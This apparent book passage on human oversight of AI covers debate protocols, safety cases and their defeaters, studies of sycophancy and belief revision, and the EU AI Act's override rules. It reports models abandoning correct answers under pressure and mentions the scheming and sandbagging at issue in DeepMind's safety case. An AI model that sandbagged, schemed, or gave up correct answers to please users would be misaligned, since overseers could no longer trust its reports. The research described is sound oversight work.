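If the overseer can't match the system in argument, another system might argue on her behalf. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system was more truthful and useful. Developers train each system to win. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, because a false answer must rest on a false step. The honest debater can point to that step, then to the false part of the step, and so on until the dispute is about something the judge can check herself.

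The proposal has a mathematical basis. A judge with limited time who checks one system's proof can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and which most computer scientists believe is much larger. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, a judge program that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When two debaters chose the six pixels to support rival answers, its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent.

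Perfect play is a strong assumption. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated-argument problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so long that neither side can find the mistake. Suppose a system defends a false conclusion with a chain of 200 steps, each of which looks 99.5 per cent certain. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all correct is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The honest debater can tell that the argument is probably wrong, but she can't name a step that is likely to be false, and any step the judge checks will probably be correct.

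The judge can't rely on a debater's claim that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument, and the judge would hear the same exchange.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then chooses a smaller claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator can give each of the 200 steps a probability of 99.5 per cent, which leaves the whole chain at 37 per cent, without having to find the mistake. The prover then has to show that one of those figures is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that under these rules an honest debater can win with about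 as much computation as its opponent uses.

The proof assumes stability, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The 200-step chain is very unstable. Its conclusion would be 82 per cent likely if each step were 99.9 per cent certain, but only 37 per cent likely if each were 99.5 per cent certain, and few judges can tell those two levels of certainty apart. A prover with a true conclusion therefore needs a more stable argument for it, such as one that uses several independent lines of evidence. Nobody knows how many important truths have such arguments.

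Experiments provide some support for debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a text that the judges couldn't see. Human judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly after a debate, against 60 per cent without one, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate gave better results than consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

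More recent findings are less encouraging about debates in which models simply try to improve one another's answers. Giovannelli and Kent cite a result that beliefs in such debates form a martingale, meaning that the expected belief after another round equals the current belief. Discussion therefore doesn't make the models more accurate on average unless some further mechanism favours corrections. Most of the gains come from majority voting, and models tend to become more confident from round to round without becoming better calibrated.

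These findings don't directly contradict Khan's, because his judges learned things from the debaters that they couldn't have found out alone. An overseer gains most from a second system that can show her something new, such as a maintenance log or the next patient's scan with the same streak on it. She should expect much less from one that only offers another opinion on an image she has already seen.

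Giovannelli and Kent's measure of a position's strength would also be dangerous in oversight. Each debater tries to raise its score, which by default is the average strength of its *n* claims multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1). A debater with a single claim of strength 1 scores 0.5, while one with nine claims of strength 0.6 scores 0.54. The multiplier favors making more claims, which may suit a debate about ethics. But in oversight, a single objection, such as that the scanner was broken, can completely answer nine mediocre arguments that all depend on the image.

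### Keeping unanswered objections on the record

Sometimes an exchange ends with an unrefuted objection, but the decision can't wait. Engineers have a practice for this in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The people who write or review a safety case look for reasons to doubt its claims, called defeaters, and attach each one to the claim it threatens.

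In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Google DeepMind claimed that to do this, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation, and used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one.

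The reviewers' objections fit the categories of ASPIC+. One undermined a premise by showing that severe harm doesn't require stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, though nobody was hiding anything. The other undercut the inference from the tests, because Google DeepMind hadn't shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing badly. Each objection removes some of the support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, without showing that it was dangerous.

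Google DeepMind listed several defeaters itself but said that its case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it hadn't estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable. They recommend that any defeater left in a finished safety case be a residual doubt whose risk somebody has assessed, communicated and accepted.

This is consistent with Dung's method, in which a single unanswered attack defeats a conclusion. An overseer can answer a defeater without refuting it, by showing that it wouldn't change the decision even if it were correct. For example, if a scanner exaggerates outlines by 1 per cent but distortion matters only above 2 per cent, the report stands despite the fault. The external review similarly requires that no credible doubt remain that *could change the conclusion*.

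The same reasoning applies to a doubt that might be serious. Suppose a team thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its tests missed a dangerous ability, and a 10 per cent chance of severe harm if they did. The doubt adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk. The team can proceed with the defeater unresolved if it can accept a total risk of 1 per cent and the other risks are small, but not if its limit is 0.1 per cent. The reviewers declined to put numbers on the strength of Google DeepMind's evidence because such figures are often little more than guesses. But without at least a rough estimate, a team can't claim to know that the risk is acceptable.

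An open defeater therefore shouldn't automatically invalidate a safety case. If it did, no case would pass for long, and the people who write them would have a strong incentive to stop recording their doubts. But an open defeater shouldn't be ignored either, because until someone assesses it, it could be one that does invalidate the case.

An objection may also stay open because the person deciding didn't understand the answer to it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers write down what they don't understand and whether it matters. It also suggests that they treat unease as a prompt to look for defeaters. The researchers worked through the method for a fictional robot company that wants to use an AI system to write code, but they haven't yet tried its tests of understanding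 on real decision-makers.

The overseer who couldn't follow the system's four paragraphs could write an entry like this: "Scanner fault at 6:00. The system replied that the image was unaffected, and I could not follow its argument about noise. Diagnosis does not rely on this scan. Physicist to check by Friday." The external reviewers argue that a safety case should state what would make it invalid. She can do the same by adding that the patient's doctor must reconsider the diagnosis if the repeat scan shows a smooth outline.

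## What a model's change of mind shows

When an overseer tells a conversational system that a nodule looks benign to her, the system may apologise and change its report. This may not mean that the first report was wrong. Many language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user whatever the merits, so the system might have apologised to anyone who objected.

In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues showed that models often drop a right answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer well-written answers that agree with them. More recent experiments also test whether a model that resists bad objections still responds to good ones.

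### Two rates

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates two ways in which a model can change its answer. It may start with a right answer and abandon it when the user pushes back without any new information. Or it may start with a wrong answer and correct it when the user supplies relevant evidence. This gives two rates:

- the share of right answers that a model abandons under a bad objection
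- the share of wrong answers that it corrects under a good one

A useful system keeps the first rate low and the second high. Either rate can mislead by itself, because a system can score perfectly on the first by never changing its answer and on the second by accepting every correction.

Suppose that a system gets 80 of 100 answers right, and that it changes its answer in response to 30 per cent of challenges, whatever their merit. If someone challenges every answer, it changes 24 of the 80 right ones and keeps 56. It also changes 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Even if all 6 of those new answers are right, only 62 of the 100 are right at the end.

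The system has conceded 30 times, and in 6 of those cases (20 per cent) its original answer was wrong. But 20 per cent of all its original answers were wrong, so the overseer can't learn anything from a concession about whether the system had made a mistake.

Now suppose that the system concedes on 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. If 20 of its 100 answers are wrong, it concedes 20 times, and 12 of those concessions are on wrong answers. A concession therefore raises the chance of error from 20 to 60 per cent. If the system keeps its answer, the chance falls to 10 per cent. A concession is evidence of error only if the system is more likely to concede when it is wrong, and the strength of that evidence is the ratio of the two concession rates.

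Real models differ greatly in this ratio. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, gave six models questions that contained a wrong suggestion, attributed either to the user or to "a Stanford professor". When OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned before answering, it adopted the user's suggestion on 1.3 per cent of the questions it had got right without one and on 7.0 per cent of those it had got wrong, a ratio of about 5. When GPT-3.5 answered without reasoning, it adopted the professor's suggestion on 77 per cent of the questions it had got right and 84 per cent of those it had got wrong, a ratio of 1.1. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 followed the professor more often when it had been right (44 per cent) than when it had been wrong (36 per cent). These models are old, and the suggestion came with the question instead of after an answer, but the differences in ratio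 show why an overseer needs figures for her own system.

### Challenges that contain no reason

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested an objection that gave no reasons: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, received the objection, replied freely and then gave a final answer. The length allowed for the reply made a large difference. With at most 96 tokens (words or parts of words), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12 per cent of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14 per cent and corrected 43 per cent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

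In the long-reply test, 34 per cent of Qwen3-4B's first answers were wrong, but at least 62 per cent of those it dropped were wrong. Its change of mind was therefore evidence of a mistake, even though the user had given it no reason to change.

Even so, challenging every answer can lower accuracy. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. The challenge helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 76 per cent for Qwen3-4B with long replies. This condition is hard to meet when a system is already accurate. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time and abandons just 2 per cent of its right answers, it must correct more than 38 per cent of its wrong ones for the challenge to raise accuracy.

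A model's apology is very weak evidence that it has changed its mind. OLMo-2 7B began 80 per cent of its full-length replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but it abandoned only 20 per cent of its correct answers. An overseer should ignore the concession and check whether the conclusion changed.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found much less encouraging results for empty challenges. Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions without answer options, and it got 119 right. Tran then varied the user's next message to separate the effect of saying "wrong" from the effect of naming an answer. When the user named an answer, it was correct in some runs and plausible but wrong in others. The table compares these results with Lee's.

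| Model and message | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice, empty challenge, short reply | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice, empty challenge, long reply | 14% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia, empty challenge | 60% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia, user names an answer without a challenge | 65% (wrong answer named) | 70% (right answer named) |
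| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia, user challenges and names an answer | 25% (wrong answer named) | 80% (right answer named) |

The empty challenge cut accuracy on the trivia questions from about 60 to 30 per cent, whereas Lee's challenge, with long replies, raised accuracy. The question format probably explains some of the difference. A model can reason through four options, and even a random switch from a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being right, but reasoning can't produce a name the model doesn't know. Reply length may also matter, since the correction rate on trivia is close to the one Lee found with short replies. But length can't explain the whole difference, because Lee's model abandoned few right answers at either length. The two experiments also used different models and wording, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

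The fourth row of the table is the most worrying for an overseer. When the user only named an answer, the model accepted correct and incorrect ones at almost the same rate. If users named the right answer whenever the model was wrong and a wrong one whenever it was right, the model would switch 134 times, and 57 of the answers it dropped, or 43 per cent, would be wrong. That is barely more than the 41 per cent of its initial answers that were wrong. Oddly, the model was better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones when the user added a challenge, and 68 per cent of the answers it then dropped were wrong.

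The 81 wrong answers were also hard to correct without outside information. Asking again corrected almost none of them, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. Stating the correct answer worked for 75 to 95 per cent, depending on the wording. In further tests on four models, Tran supplied one sentence from a reference document. This corrected 67 to 76 per cent of persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer, and at most 12 per cent when it didn't.

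If this holds outside trivia, undercutting objections are less likely to work. An overseer who says "The scanner was miscalibrated" gives a system a reason to withdraw its diagnosis without offering another. A model that changes its answer only when given a replacement may keep a conclusion it has no good reason to hold.

### Newer models under challenge

Lee and Tran used small models, but larger ones also change their answers when challenged. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven frontier models with arguments against their correct answers, written by other models or by the same model. The models abandoned between 17.5 and 97.3 per cent of those answers. Longer arguments were no more effective on average, though they swayed some models more and others less. Every model changed its answers more often when the experimenters presented the argument as the model's own.

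*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested models as tutors in statics, the branch of engineering concerned with forces in structures such as bridges. Each model saw a student's correct solution and a message from the student insisting that it was wrong. GLM-5.3-Flash confirmed 46.5 per cent of the correct solutions, and Gemini 4 Argon confirmed 98.5 per cent. This rate alone doesn't show whether a model can tell correct work from incorrect work, since a tutor that approved everything would score 100 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed 92.5 per cent of the correct solutions but solved only 86.0 per cent of the problems on its own. Checking a solution may be easier than producing one, or the model may have approved some work that it couldn't check.

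A low rate of caving can also come from reluctance to change at all. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted the same suggestion from a user and from a source described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21 per cent of the time from the user and 27 per cent from the reliable source, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 and 98 per cent of the time. Opus 5 refused some revisions it should have made. Each model was roughly 1.3 times as likely to follow the reliable source as the user, so by that measure Opus 5 was no better at telling the two apart.

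### Where in training the tendency arises

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example conversations. In preference training, it learns to produce answers that people, or models standing in for people, rate more highly. Feng and colleagues repeat the common explanation that preference training causes sycophancy because raters like answers that agree with them.

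Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of small open models whose developers have published a copy from every stage. They ran three tests on each copy. One counted how often the model abandoned a right answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argued back. The other two measured agreement with the user's opinions and flattery in personal advice.

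After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning also showed the models 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

In the test of abandoned answers, which is closest to an overseer's objection, the models did worst straight after pre-training. They abandoned 59 to 78 per cent of their right answers at that stage, compared with 43 to 68 per cent in the finished versions. Models straight after pre-training often produce malformed replies, so instability may explain this result more than deference does. Agreement with users' opinions, however, rose over the whole of training, from about 72 per cent to between 92 and 94 per cent. In one family of models, the largest single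 increase came from a later stage that rewarded the model for answers a program could verify.

This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause, at least in small models. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may still have had an influence through the example conversations. Frontier models wrote many of those conversations, and their developers had already trained them on preferences.

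### Keeping a conclusion after its defeat

In the experiments so far, most of the problems came from models that changed their minds too easily. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) found models making the opposite mistake, keeping their conclusions when new facts defeated them.

DeReLab is a program that generates conversations about invented things with names such as Kitylu and Atool, so that a model can't answer from memory. In a simplified example, the model might read that Atools are normally blue and that Kitylu is an Atool, and then have to decide whether Kitylu is blue. It should answer "yes". In the next message, it learns that Kitylu belongs to an exceptional group of Atools that aren't blue, and it should change its answer to "no". The program computes the correct answer after each new fact.

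Sadhu and colleagues generated 900 conversations with 18,390 questions and gave them to nine models, running one both with and without extended thinking. Some conversations concern default rules, which hold unless there is an exception, and may include sources that differ in authority. Others concern categories whose members inherit properties from a larger category. After each update, the model outputs "yes", "no" or "unknown" to indicate whether the conclusion holds. In the default-rule conversations, it also classifies the update as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect.

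They then took the cases where a model had just answered "yes" and subtracted its accuracy after defeating updates from its accuracy after supporting ones. With default rules, the gap was 93.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1, which answered correctly after only 3.5 per cent of the defeating updates. The gap was 67 points for both GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B, but only 8 for Gemma-4-12B. With inherited properties, it shrank to 25 points for GPT-5.1 and almost nothing for GPT-5-mini, but it was larger than with default rules in five of the ten set-ups, including Gemma-4-12B, where it was 18 points.

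Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a model that simply repeated its last answer could produce the same gap. The correct answer is still "yes" after a supporting update, so such a model would get every supporting update right and every defeating one wrong, even with no preference for evidence that supports its answer. Sadhu and colleagues say they didn't investigate the cause.

Whatever the cause, the models often failed to revise a conclusion even after correctly labelling an update as weakening it, like the radiologist who understood the log entry and signed the report anyway. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4 per cent of the defeating updates, but gave the correct new answer after only 20.3 per cent of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1 and 14.9 per cent.

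The labels are not a reliable sign of understanding either. When the researchers asked about the effect of an update before asking whether the conclusion still held, Gemma-4-31B's share of correct labels fell from 97 to 26 per cent. Qwen3-32B's gap between supporting and defeating evidence also grew, from 67 to 82 points. So if a system agrees that an objection weakens its conclusion, the overseer still has to ask whether the conclusion stands.

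Extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, reduced Qwen3-32B's gap with default rules from 67 points to 1. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and its gap was as large as Qwen3-32B's without thinking. Two reasoning models are too few to show when thinking helps.

Some models reacted to updates that should have made no difference. When an update about inherited properties concerned a different branch of the categories, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer more than a third of the time, while GPT-5.1 did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1-70B often labelled an update as weakening a conclusion that earlier facts had already defeated, apparently because the update sounded negative. An overseer's objection could mislead a model in the same way if it sounds negative but is irrelevant.

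### Working out which claims still stand

DeReLab's conversations test models on one conclusion at a time. The ArgGYM benchmark, which Deveci and colleagues built on ASPIC+, tests them on whole networks of arguments. Its 1,440 problems cover twelve tasks. In six of these the model analyses or formalises a dispute, and in the other six it changes the dispute so that a particular claim stands or falls. A model completes a problem only if every required part of its answer is right.

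Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, completing 82.4 per cent of problems at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 62.9 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45.0 per cent. The researchers didn't test Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so other current systems may do better. DeReLab omitted both Claude and Gemini, and GPT-5.1 is older than the GPT-5.6 Luna in *TrussTutor-Bench*.

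Diagnosing defeat is the task closest to an overseer's problem. The model has to find where the support for a claim fails and which defeaters are responsible. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only 57.5 per cent of these problems, although its average score for partly correct answers was 93.6 out of 100. It usually found most of what had gone wrong, but an almost complete diagnosis may still leave the overseer with the wrong conclusion if it misses a decisive defeater, such as the scanner fault that undermines the report.

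Gemini 3.8 Flash also did better under the last-link principle (92.9 per cent) than under the weakest-link principle (71.8 per cent), which suits a scan better. But the two sets contained different problems, so the principle may not explain the whole difference.

Deveci and colleagues then used their automatic checker to train Qwen3.5-4B, rewarding it for complete answers and giving some credit for partly correct ones. On problems not used in training, its success rate rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. Most of the gain came from tasks that involve changing a dispute, where the rate rose from 24.4 to 80.0 per cent. On the analytical tasks it rose only from 16.4 to 26.6 per cent.

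Training therefore improved the model's ability to make a claim stand or fall much more than its ability to judge which claims stood. This could be a problem in a system that has to answer an overseer, because the system might get better at defending its conclusions without getting much better at recognising when they have been defeated. The model's score on Belief-R, a test of revising conclusions in ordinary language, stayed at about 50 per cent. Both before and after training, it almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence required it. Deveci and colleagues trained only one small model once, so other training might do more.

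### Remedies and their side effects

The easiest remedy is to tell a model not to be sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested this with debate questions that have no agreed answer. They added a remark such as "It is certainly the case" to one copy of a question and the opposite remark to another, then compared how often the model answered "yes". Their score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, so 0 means the remarks made no difference and 1 means the model answered "yes" ten times as often when the remark favored "yes" as when it favored "no".

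The instruction "Do not be sycophantic" made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. It made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 over-correct and disagree with the user more than they had without it. In Lee's experiment, an instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B.

Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with worked examples that led the model through a few questions, including what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite. This brought the score close to zero for most models. But Claude Haiku, which already leaned against the user on these questions, reached −0.37 when the remarks were most confident. At that score, a model says "yes" about 2.4 times as often after hearing that the answer is certainly no. An overseer can't rely on such a system's disagreement any more than on a sycophantic system's agreement. Any remedy of this kind also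 needs a check that the model still takes real evidence into account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so when the researchers tested it with the same method.

Reasoning before answering usually helps too. When Qwen-2.5-7B answered at once in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, it adopted the professor's wrong suggestion on 84 per cent of the questions it had originally got right. When it reasoned first, it did so on 21 per cent. But reasoning first raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 8 to 17 per cent when the suggestions came from users.

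When a model gives in after reasoning, the reasoning can make the mistake harder to spot. Feng and colleagues found models justifying the user's wrong answer with bad arithmetic, invented facts or contradictory steps. On questions of opinion, the models left out opposing considerations. The length, vocabulary, grammar and tone of the reasoning hardly changed when a prompt contained a biased suggestion. An overseer will therefore have to check a step or two herself if she wants to know whether a system reasoned its way to her view or merely justified it.

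A developer can also intervene inside the model. Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity in the direction associated with keeping an answer. At one setting, when the model had no room to reason in its reply, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1 per cent to zero. The share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and overall accuracy didn't change. Applying the adjustment only to right answers would have avoided the loss of corrections and raised accuracy by as much as 6.9 points. But users can't know for certain which answers are right, and when Lee relied on a prediction instead, accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points.

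That result suggests why sycophancy is hard to train away. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones has no good basis for deciding which to keep when challenged. Developers can make it change its answers less or more readily, but it will then keep more wrong answers or abandon more right ones unless they also improve its ability to judge its answers or the evidence against them. Lee's results with long replies are encouraging because room to reason greatly increased self-correction and added comparatively little caving.

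### Putting a good and a bad objection to the same answer

An overseer can find out whether her own system responds to reasons by giving it two objections to the same answer. She should put each to a separate copy of the conversation, so that the first doesn't influence the reply to the second, and make them about equally long and equally confident. For the scan, they might be:

- *Good:* "The scanner failed its test at six this morning. The log says that it makes smooth outlines look ragged, and nobody recalibrated it before this scan."
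- *Bad:* "The scanner had its cover replaced at six this morning. The log says that the new cover is white, and nobody told me before this scan."

The system should withdraw its report after the good objection and keep it after the bad one. If it withdraws both times, giving in to the good objection isn't evidence that it recognised that the objection defeated its conclusion. If it keeps the report both times, its confidence is equally uninformative. The overseer must allow it to answer "cannot tell" as well as "malignant" or "benign".

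The CoPE-Bench tests in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) suggest a harder version of this test. They combine pressure towards one answer with information that supports another, so the model's choice shows which influenced it. The overseer could report the scanner fault and insist in the same message that the nodule is benign. She wants the system to answer "cannot tell", whereas a stubborn system will still answer "malignant" and a sycophantic one will answer "benign".

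One pair of replies could be a fluke, so a hospital should run the test on perhaps 50 old cases, with no patient's treatment depending on the result. If the system withdraws 45 reports after the good objection and 5 after the bad one, it is responding to the difference between them. If it withdraws 45 after the good objection and 40 after the bad one, it is mostly responding to being challenged. The hospital should include both "malignant" and "benign" reports, in case the system withdraws one kind more easily than the other, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model.

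## Setting the output aside: the options, the law and the system's duty to comply

An overseer who has weighed an objection still has to decide what happens to the output. She has four options:

- *Keep it.* The hospital acts on the report as if nobody had objected. This is right if the objection fails, or if it succeeds but makes no difference to what the patient needs.
- *Suspend it and seek evidence.* Nobody relies on the report until someone has repeated the scan, checked the log or asked a second reader.
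- *Replace it.* The overseer puts another conclusion in its place, such as "benign" for "malignant".
- *Stop the system.* It produces no more reports until someone has found the fault.

Most other interventions are versions of these. Gaube and colleagues mention flagging a case and escalating a decision, which are ways of suspending an output. They also mention retraining or redesigning a system, which a hospital might ask for after stopping it.

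The overseer needs more evidence to replace a report than to suspend it. An undercutting defeater such as the scanner fault is enough to suspend a report of malignancy, but not to change it to "benign".

Overriding one report fixes the problem for only one patient. If the fault affects every image from that scanner, the next patient's report will be just as bad, so the hospital also has to stop using the scanner.

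### When a weakened conclusion still calls for action

Losing a belief doesn't always mean dropping the action it supported. Let *p* be the probability that a nodule is malignant, *C* the cost of following up a benign nodule and *M* the cost of missing a malignant one. If the hospital does nothing, its expected cost is *pM*. If it follows up, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Following up is therefore better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

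*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless scan, as assumed earlier, the threshold for following up is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. In the earlier example, the radiologist's contrary reading and a negative biopsy cut the probability of malignancy from 95 to 33 per cent. The nodule is now probably benign, so nobody should still believe the report. But the hospital should still follow up, because 33 per cent is almost seven times the threshold.

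The estimates of how bad a missed cancer and a needless scan would be are guesses, but this decision doesn't depend much on them. At a 33 per cent chance of cancer, follow-up is worthwhile as long as a missed cancer is more than about twice as bad as a needless scan.

The threshold also shows which further evidence is worth collecting. Suppose the overseer asks a second radiologist, who is right 80 per cent of the time, to look at the old image. Even if he says "benign" and his mistakes are independent of everyone else's, the probability falls only to 11 per cent. The hospital would follow up whichever answer he gave, so asking him can't change the decision. A repeat scan could change it. If the system reads a new image as benign, and doesn't repeat any mistake it made on the old one, the probability falls to 2.5 per cent and the follow-up can end.

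An undercutting defeater can change what the hospital should do without being evidence of cancer. In the screening programme, where 5 per cent of nodules are malignant, a "benign" report leaves a 0.3 per cent chance of malignancy, so the patient can go home. If the scanner turns out to have been useless that morning, the report is no longer evidence that her nodule is benign. The chance returns to 5 per cent, just above the threshold, so the hospital should scan her again.

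Each action has its own threshold:

| Action | Cost if needless | Cost of not acting when needed | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the scan | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Stop the system for a morning | 20 | 100 | 16.7% |
| Operate without further tests | 40 | 2 | 95.2% |

The decision to stop the system depends on the probability of a general fault, such as a bad software update. The figures are based on a needless stop delaying 20 patients, with a harm of 1 each, and a broken system causing the hospital to miss five cancers. For operating at once, the harm from not acting is only 2, because a patient with cancer loses a few days while the hospital does a biopsy. Even the 95 per cent probability of cancer after an unchallenged report isn't quite enough to justify operating at once. A surgeon who refuses to operate and a radiologist who orders another scan may therefore agree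 on how likely cancer is.

### What the AI Act requires

In the European Union, the power to set an output aside will be part of the law. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts special duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the people who oversee such a system must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
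- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These requirements concern the system's design, so they fall first on the provider, the company that puts it on the market. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, may have to put some of the safeguards in place. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises Article 26 as requiring the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

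Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out that it is hard to tell whether anyone has met these requirements. A regulator can check that a hospital appointed someone and sent her on a course, but can't easily check whether she would overrule a wrong report. The experiments on human overrides give little reason to assume she would. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody explains how to do the job or even who should do it.

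Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either of them can block the action by declining to confirm. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm only 4 per cent of the false matches, but at least one of them rejects 19 per cent of the true ones. That is a sensible trade-off when a false match could lead to someone's arrest. However, the EU or a member state can waive the rule by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate, and these are the areas where false matches are likely to do the most harm.

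None of this applies yet to most high-risk systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education, access to essential services, policing and the courts
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are, or are safety components of, products covered by the EU laws in Annex I.

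A system that scores loan applicants would normally be in the first group, while one that reads scans is more likely to be in the second, as a medical device.

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, in three documents. One covers general principles and the other two cover the two annexes, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The consultation closed on 23 June. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the guidelines won't be binding, though authorities will probably use them as a benchmark, and the final version should appear before the duties apply.

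According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), these guidelines cover only which systems count as high-risk, and guidance on how to comply will follow. The guidelines therefore won't help an overseer decide when to override a system.

The Commission's draft discourages one way of avoiding the rules. A bank might argue that its loan-scoring system isn't high-risk because an employee makes the final decision. Mondaq reports the Commission's position that human involvement doesn't affect the classification, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Bauer reads the draft more narrowly, to mean that human involvement makes no difference if the person can't in fact overturn the output. On either reading, having an employee who approves every score doesn't help the bank's case. On Mondaq's reading, even an excellent overseer wouldn't take the system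 out of the high-risk class. That seems the better rule, since otherwise a bank could escape the duty to provide good oversight by promising to provide it.

### Whether an overseer has to give reasons

Under Article 14, an overseer must be able to disregard an output in any particular situation, and the article doesn't require her to justify the override. This suits cases in which she has good grounds for doubt but can't name a fault, such as the morning when nine scans out of twenty came back malignant.

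Other rules may still require reasons. A doctor usually has to record why she chose a treatment, and a public authority often has to explain its decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. But these duties concern the decision about the patient or applicant, and apply whether the overseer accepts or rejects the output.

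An employer can and should also ask for reasons, because otherwise nobody can learn from the overrides. But the overseer should be able to set the output aside at once and explain afterwards. If the software blocks an override until a manager has approved the explanation, she can only request an override.

It also matters whether overseers have to explain acceptances. If accepting a report takes one click and rejecting it takes a paragraph, a tired radiologist has a reason to accept it that has nothing to do with the scan. A hospital could avoid this by asking her for a sentence of explanation on a random sample of reports, whether she accepted or rejected them.

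### Contesting an automated decision

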